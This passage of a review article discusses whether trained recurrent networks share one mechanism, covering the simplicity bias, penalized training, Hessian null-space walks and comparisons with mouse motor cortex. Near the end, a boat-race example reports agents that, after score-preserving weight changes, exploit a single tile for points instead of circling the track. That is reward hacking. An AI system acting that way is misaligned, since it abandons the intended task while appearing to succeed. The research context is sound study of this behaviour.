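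A larger spread of errors means that two networks with a low DSA distance on training trials may still behave differently outside those trials. The networks don't necessarily have different solutions in Turner and colleagues' sense, since one mechanism might be failing to different degrees. Whether similar dynamics come with similar behaviour also depends on what made the dynamics similar, because harder tasks made both dynamics and behaviour more alike.

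If larger networks are more alike, size could also explain some of the disagreement between the two original studies, because Turner and colleagues' networks were all smaller than those of Maheswaranathan and colleagues.

Using a bigger network may not be enough to remove the variety, however. Huang and colleagues got their result by holding the strength of feature learning roughly constant as the networks grew. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to do less feature learning, which can make their dynamics more varied.

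### How training selects a mechanism

Even on the same task, the learning rate alone can determine which mechanism a network learns. In an example from Kurtkaya and colleagues, a network trained with a learning rate of 0.001 formed slow points, one trained at 0.01 formed a limit cycle, and one trained at 1 failed to learn. The two successful networks had similar activity during the trial and diverged only afterwards.

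Kurtkaya and colleagues plotted the results of their large set of short-term memory networks by delay and learning rate, and found separate regions for slow points, limit cycles and failure. The delay seems to matter because the task requires memory. In a version that didn't require holding anything in memory, trial length made little difference to whether the network could learn.

These results complicate the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. With a long delay, slow points become rare because training at a given learning rate can't reach them, although they could still do the task. So a harder task can reduce the variety among trained networks, which is what Huang and colleagues measured, without reducing the number of solutions that exist, which is what the contravariance principle is about. The variety also may not fall steadily as the delay grows. Both mechanisms can appear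 near the boundary between the two regions, so lengthening the delay could first add a second mechanism and only later remove the original one.

Requiring the output to return to zero after the response eliminated slow-point solutions, one of the two mechanisms. This fits the conjecture about output timing a little better, because the requirement specified the output for a longer part of the trial. But the network only had to keep its output at zero during that added time, so even an output that conveys very little can rule out a solution if the task specifies when it must occur.

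In their survey, Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each configuration. This is sensible for getting good networks, but it means they didn't look for mechanisms that appear only at other rates. Other solutions may also exist even when a large population of trained networks finds similar ones. Qian and Pehlevan cite a study by Pagan and colleagues of a closely related task, context-dependent decision-making, in which a large population of trained RNNs occupied only one corner of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from brains.

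## Does ordinary training show every solution, and are the solutions connected?

Trained networks may all use the same mechanism because the task allows only one, or because the training method finds only one of several. Training more networks in the same way can't separate these explanations. Researchers have therefore studied which solutions gradient training tends to produce, and have looked for others with methods designed to avoid that tendency.

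### Why training tends to find simple solutions

Turner and Barak, in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* (2023), trained networks on two tasks at once. Each task had its own input and output channels and required a particular kind of dynamics, such as a pair of fixed points, a limit cycle or a line attractor. When the loss ignored the output of whichever task was not in use, the activity for the two tasks overlapped so much that a linear classifier failed to separate it in nearly all the networks. When the unused output had to stay at zero, the tasks ended up with separate attractors. Turner and Barak call the tendency to share attractors and reuse dynamics the simplicity bias.

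They trace it to the order in which attractors form. At first, activity in these networks decays to zero after any input. During training, an eigenvalue of the recurrent weight matrix passes 1 and, as in the two-neuron network, a pair of stable fixed points appears. Inputs from both tasks then lead to these points. If the network can reduce the error on both tasks by using them, there is no pressure to create more. When networks learned two to six fixed-point tasks at once, the number of eigenvalues above 1 grew with the number of tasks if the network had to control every output, but stayed at one if the loss ignored the unused outputs.

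Turner and Barak also took networks that had learned separate attractors and kept training them under the looser rule, with added noise. The attractors stayed separate. This more elaborate solution therefore also works under the looser rule, but networks trained under that rule from scratch hardly ever learn it.

*KPFlow* (Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) studies a related effect called dynamic collapse, in which gradient training produces low-dimensional solutions built from fixed points and similar structures. Qian and Pehlevan use the term for a frequent result of this, where different networks trained on one task end up with effectively the same minimal solution. Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 networks, with widely varying scales of starting weights, to remember a position on a circle and reproduce it after a delay. Before training, activity settled to a single point in networks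 with small weights and was chaotic in those with large weights. Capturing 95% of the variance in one of the chaotic networks took about 40 dimensions. After training, the networks typically had a low-dimensional ring of fixed points whatever the scale of their starting weights, although activity remained somewhat higher-dimensional when that scale was larger.

To explain this, Hazelden and colleagues split the effect of one training step on the network's activity into three operations:

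$$\delta z = -\,\mathcal{P}\,\mathcal{K}\,\mathcal{P}^{*}(\mathrm{Err})$$

Here $\mathcal{P}^{*}$ carries the error signal backward through time, $\mathcal{K}$ converts it into a weight change and the resulting push on the dynamics, and $\mathcal{P}$ carries that push forward through time to give the change in activity, $\delta z$. $\mathcal{K}$ is the bottleneck because gradient descent builds each weight change from the inputs and activity the network already has. In a vanilla network, the effective dimension of $\mathcal{K}$ therefore can't exceed that of the inputs plus that of the activity. Even for the largest starting weights, this dimension was only about 7, while $\mathcal{P}$ had far more dimensions. Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the collapse comes from the network's structure as well as from the task.

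This limits what one step can do, but thousands of steps could in principle add up to something more complicated, so it doesn't prove that training must end in a simple solution. It does give a reason, independent of what the task requires, to expect trained networks to share a mechanism. To find out whether the task requires the usual mechanism, researchers have to look for a network that solves the task without it.

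### Training a network to be different

Qian and Pehlevan did this by changing the loss. They first train a reference network in the ordinary way. They then train a second network on the same task with a penalty for resembling the first:

$$\mathcal{L}' = \mathcal{L} + \lambda\, S(R_2^{\perp}, R_1^{\perp})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual task error, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $S$ measures how well a linear formula can predict the reference network's activity, $R_1$, from the new network's activity, $R_2$. The symbol ⊥ means that the part of the activity that drives the output is removed first, because two successful networks are bound to share it. A third network can then be trained with a penalty for resembling each of the first two.

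The penalty is on how well the new network's activity predicts the reference's. If it were on the reverse prediction, the new network could reduce it by keeping a copy of the old solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity that the reference couldn't predict. This doesn't work against the actual penalty, because the copy would still predict the reference perfectly.

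The comparison group was 40 standard networks per task, ten at each of four starting weight scales. On context-dependent integration, all 40 found the usual line attractors. The penalized networks oscillated instead, and did not directly use their fixed points, which were unstable, to store the running total. In standard networks, activity in the two contexts occupied different regions of state space, while in penalized networks it followed paths of different shapes. Measured by DSA, the penalized networks were much further from the standard ones than the standard ones were from each other.

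Similarly, on the flip-flop task, one penalized network had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories, and another had a fixed point for each memory, but none of them were stable. On the circular memory task that Hazelden and colleagues used, a rotation replaced the ring of fixed points and kept the remembered angles in order.

The alternatives usually did a little worse than standard networks under the conditions used in training, and their flip-flop outputs had small but visible imperfections. But one was moderately more accurate at integration when the inputs were very noisy. Another was significantly more accurate at circular memory when noise was high and the delay took up most of the trial, though it was significantly worse when the delay was short.

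Given those imperfections, a defender of universality could argue that only the usual mechanism does the task really well. The results on noisy trials weaken this argument, because which network is best depends on the test. Qian and Pehlevan analysed only two penalized networks per task, which shows that other solutions exist but not how many there are. They used gradient descent throughout, so it can build these solutions, but the ordinary loss doesn't lead it to them.

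### Small weights, low activity and noise

Ordinary training might miss solutions that would benefit brains. In their October 2026 paper on recalling the size of a pulse after a delay, Qian and Pehlevan work out which solutions are best by each of three standards: small weights, low total activity and low sensitivity to noise.

If only the weights have to be small, the best network has a single persistent mode, a pattern of activity that barely decays. The input, recurrent weights and output all align with this pattern, much as in a line attractor. Under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small starting weights finds a very similar solution, so the simplicity bias in this task amounts to a preference for small weights.

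If activity has to be low but weights don't, keeping a pattern going throughout the delay uses more activity than necessary. The network can instead start with a signal near zero and pass it along a chain of modes that amplifies it, so that it peaks when the answer is due. Longer chains time the peak more precisely. For a chain of $m$ modes and a delay $\tau$, the activity penalty scales roughly as $\tau/m$ and the weight penalty as $m^3/\tau^2$. Doubling the length of the chain therefore about halves the activity penalty but multiplies the weight penalty by about eight.

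Low activity also makes the network more sensitive to noise. Let $\tilde{x}(t)$ be the activity at time $t$ produced by a pulse of size 1, and let $\tilde{q}(t)$ describe how much a small nudge to each neuron at that time would change the final output. The output must equal 1, so the two vectors satisfy

$$\tilde{q}(t)^{\top}\tilde{x}(t) = 1$$

at every moment of the delay. If the activity is small, the output has to depend on it strongly, and then it also depends strongly on any noise. Adding up the squared sizes over time gives a total activity $E_x$ and a total sensitivity $E_q$ with

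$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

For a network at this limit, halving the activity cost doubles the sensitivity to noise.

The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but Qian and Pehlevan found a similar trade-off in tanh networks that had to remember one of two stimuli. These networks stored the stimuli at two stable fixed points when the penalty on weights was strong. When the weight penalty fell below a critical level relative to the activity penalty, the fixed points disappeared and the networks used precisely timed bursts of activity. This is consistent with the good performance of some oscillating networks under heavy noise, because Qian and Pehlevan hadn't trained those networks to keep their activity low. Solutions without stable fixed points can therefore be either more or less robust than the usual kind.

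### Are the solutions isolated from one another?

Even if many solutions exist, training might miss most of them because they are cut off from each other. Turner and colleagues concluded that solutions are "isolated in parameter space", so that the starting weights largely determine which one a network finds.

Turner and colleagues' direct evidence that solutions are isolated comes from the two-neuron network, and it is mixed. Some solutions form separate islands, but one continuous band joins two kinds of dynamics. For the networks of 20 to 50 neurons, they sorted the solutions into types but did not test whether a path of networks that all perform the task well joins one type to another. Different starting weights led to different types, but that would also happen if the types were connected, because training stops once the loss is low enough and does not continue along the path to another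 type.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, looked for such paths directly. They start from a trained network with weights $\theta_0$ and measure how far the outputs of a changed network, with weights $\theta$, drift from the original ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

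This loss is zero at the starting network and can't be lower anywhere, so for a small weight change $\delta$ it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian, contains the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which a small change alters the outputs a lot. Those with eigenvalues near zero are flat directions, in which the outputs barely change. The method repeats a short cycle:

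1. Find the flat directions at the current weights.
2. Take a small step along one of them, either at random or in whichever flat direction most increases a chosen property, such as the difference from the original network.
3. Take a few ordinary gradient steps to bring the outputs back to the original ones.
4. If the loss is still too high, undo the step, shorten it and try again.

The correction is necessary because a direction that is flat at one point curves away further on.

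Huang and colleagues applied this to networks of 64 neurons that had learned the flip-flop task with the usual eight stable fixed points. In one walk along randomly chosen flat directions, all eight fixed points disappeared. The network still kept its memories in eight separate regions of state space, but the activity within each region kept drifting, mostly in directions that don't affect the output. Walks steered away from the original network changed the number of fixed points and produced even more unusual dynamics. All the networks kept an accuracy above 99.9%, but one steered network recovered less well when its activity was disturbed, and another gradually lost its memories during long periods without input.

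The flip-flop task had been one of the best examples of universality, so this is strong evidence that its usual mechanism isn't the only one. Whether it proves that the solutions are connected depends on how much error a solution may have. Huang and colleagues stopped the original training at a loss of 0.00005 but let the loss rise to 0.01 during the walks, 200 times higher. A loss of 0.01 is well above the threshold that Turner and colleagues used, though it typically means an error of about 0.1 on outputs of +1 or −1, which is too small to flip a bit. At a stricter threshold, some of the paths might break.

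The new networks are more than slightly damaged versions of the old ones, though. When Huang and colleagues resumed ordinary training from the ends of steered walks, the loss fell and the networks settled near those endpoints. They kept their unusual properties and came no closer to the original network.

Huang and colleagues started walks from ten separately trained networks, and each walk stayed closer in weight space to its own starting network than to any of the others. There may therefore be many separate regions of good solutions, as Turner and colleagues thought, but the flip-flop result shows that a region can contain more than one mechanism. Nobody has yet explored the timing tasks in this way, so whether this is also true of them remains unknown.

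Solutions can form a connected region even when the starting weights strongly influence which one training finds. The loss barely changes along a flat direction, so gradient descent moves very little along it. Training therefore stops near the point where it first reaches a low loss, and the simplicity bias makes that point likely to be a simple solution. The rest of the region can contain equally usable networks that training never reaches.

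Network size may widen this gap. In image classifiers, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks had a larger proportion of flat directions, while classifiers with more categories had a smaller proportion. The 2025 study by Huang, Singh and colleagues found that larger recurrent networks become more alike when feature learning is held roughly constant. Together, the results suggest that a larger network has more alternative solutions near it, but that training reaches a narrower set of them. This is a conjecture, because the two studies used different kinds of network.

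### Image classifiers and reward-seeking agents

The same method finds alternatives in much larger networks. Huang and colleagues applied it to a vision transformer with 22 million weights, an image-recognition network that processes a picture as a set of patches. They changed the weights to make the network's internal activity as different as possible from the original's while holding its outputs fixed on 512 photographs. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on a standard image test fell by less than one percentage point. Yet by a common measure of representational geometry, the new network resembled the original less than any of seven other trained models or even an untrained network did. Random weight changes that reduced accuracy by the same amount left the geometry almost unchanged, so damage to the network can't explain the result.

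Other researchers have argued that large models converge on similar representations because they approach a shared picture of reality. This experiment suggests that the training method may account for some of the convergence. It is weaker evidence that the new network uses a different mechanism from the original, because a network's geometry can change a lot while its computation changes little. The new network also still made mistakes on largely the same images as the original.

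In reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions that earn reward, the alternatives are easier to recognise because they behave differently. One recurrent network controlled a simulated fly that had to find the source of an odour. With the original network, the fly surged upwind through the plume and swept from side to side when it lost the scent. After a walk that preserved the network's estimated reward, the fly instead tracked the edge of the plume smoothly. It was just as successful as the original under training conditions, and it reached the source more than twice as often when the wind changed direction partway through.

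Huang and colleagues also tested a boat race in which an agent should circle a track. It earns points for entering certain tiles in the right direction, so it can also score by stepping on and off a single tile without going around the track. This is reward hacking, or exploiting the way a reward is defined instead of doing the intended task. Ten agents trained on actual progress around the track all learned to circle it. Huang and colleagues then searched for different behaviour that would keep the points, and three of the ten walks ended in agents that exploited the single tile.

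This shows that a few small weight changes that preserve the score can turn a well-behaved agent into one that has abandoned the task. Ordinary training can also find the exploit when agents are trained on the points, which is why Huang and colleagues trained the original ten on progress.

### Which solutions do brains use?

Brain recordings give some support to the usual solution for context-dependent integration. Qian and Pehlevan note that brains, like standard networks but unlike the penalized ones, represent the relevant quantities in stable, linear form during similar tasks. They argue that unrealistic solutions are still useful, because comparing them with the usual one can show when and why simple solutions match biology.

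In an October 2026 paper, Qian and Pehlevan modelled anterior lateral motor cortex, a brain area that is active while a mouse remembers which way to respond. They trained networks to reproduce the part of the recorded activity that reflects the animal's choice, up to just after the cue to respond, and then checked how well the networks predicted the rest of that signal. Networks with the strongest pressure for small weights predicted a signal that never decayed, and those with the strongest pressure for low activity predicted one that decayed too fast. The best match came from an intermediate balance, with noise added during training. Networks trained with pressure for lower activity also reproduced a puzzling feature of the recordings, in which patterns that account for little of the activity can have a large effect on the choice. Because the networks were fitted to the recordings, this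 isn't an independent prediction of how mice do the task, but it suggests that the small-weight solution, which ordinary training favours, is the wrong model for this area.

The trained RNNs in Pagan and colleagues' *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2025) filled only one corner of the space of possible solutions, which suggests that ordinary training can miss much of that space even when its usual solution resembles the recordings. Therefore, even if networks trained this way agree closely with one another, they can't show which of the solutions compatible with the recordings an animal uses.
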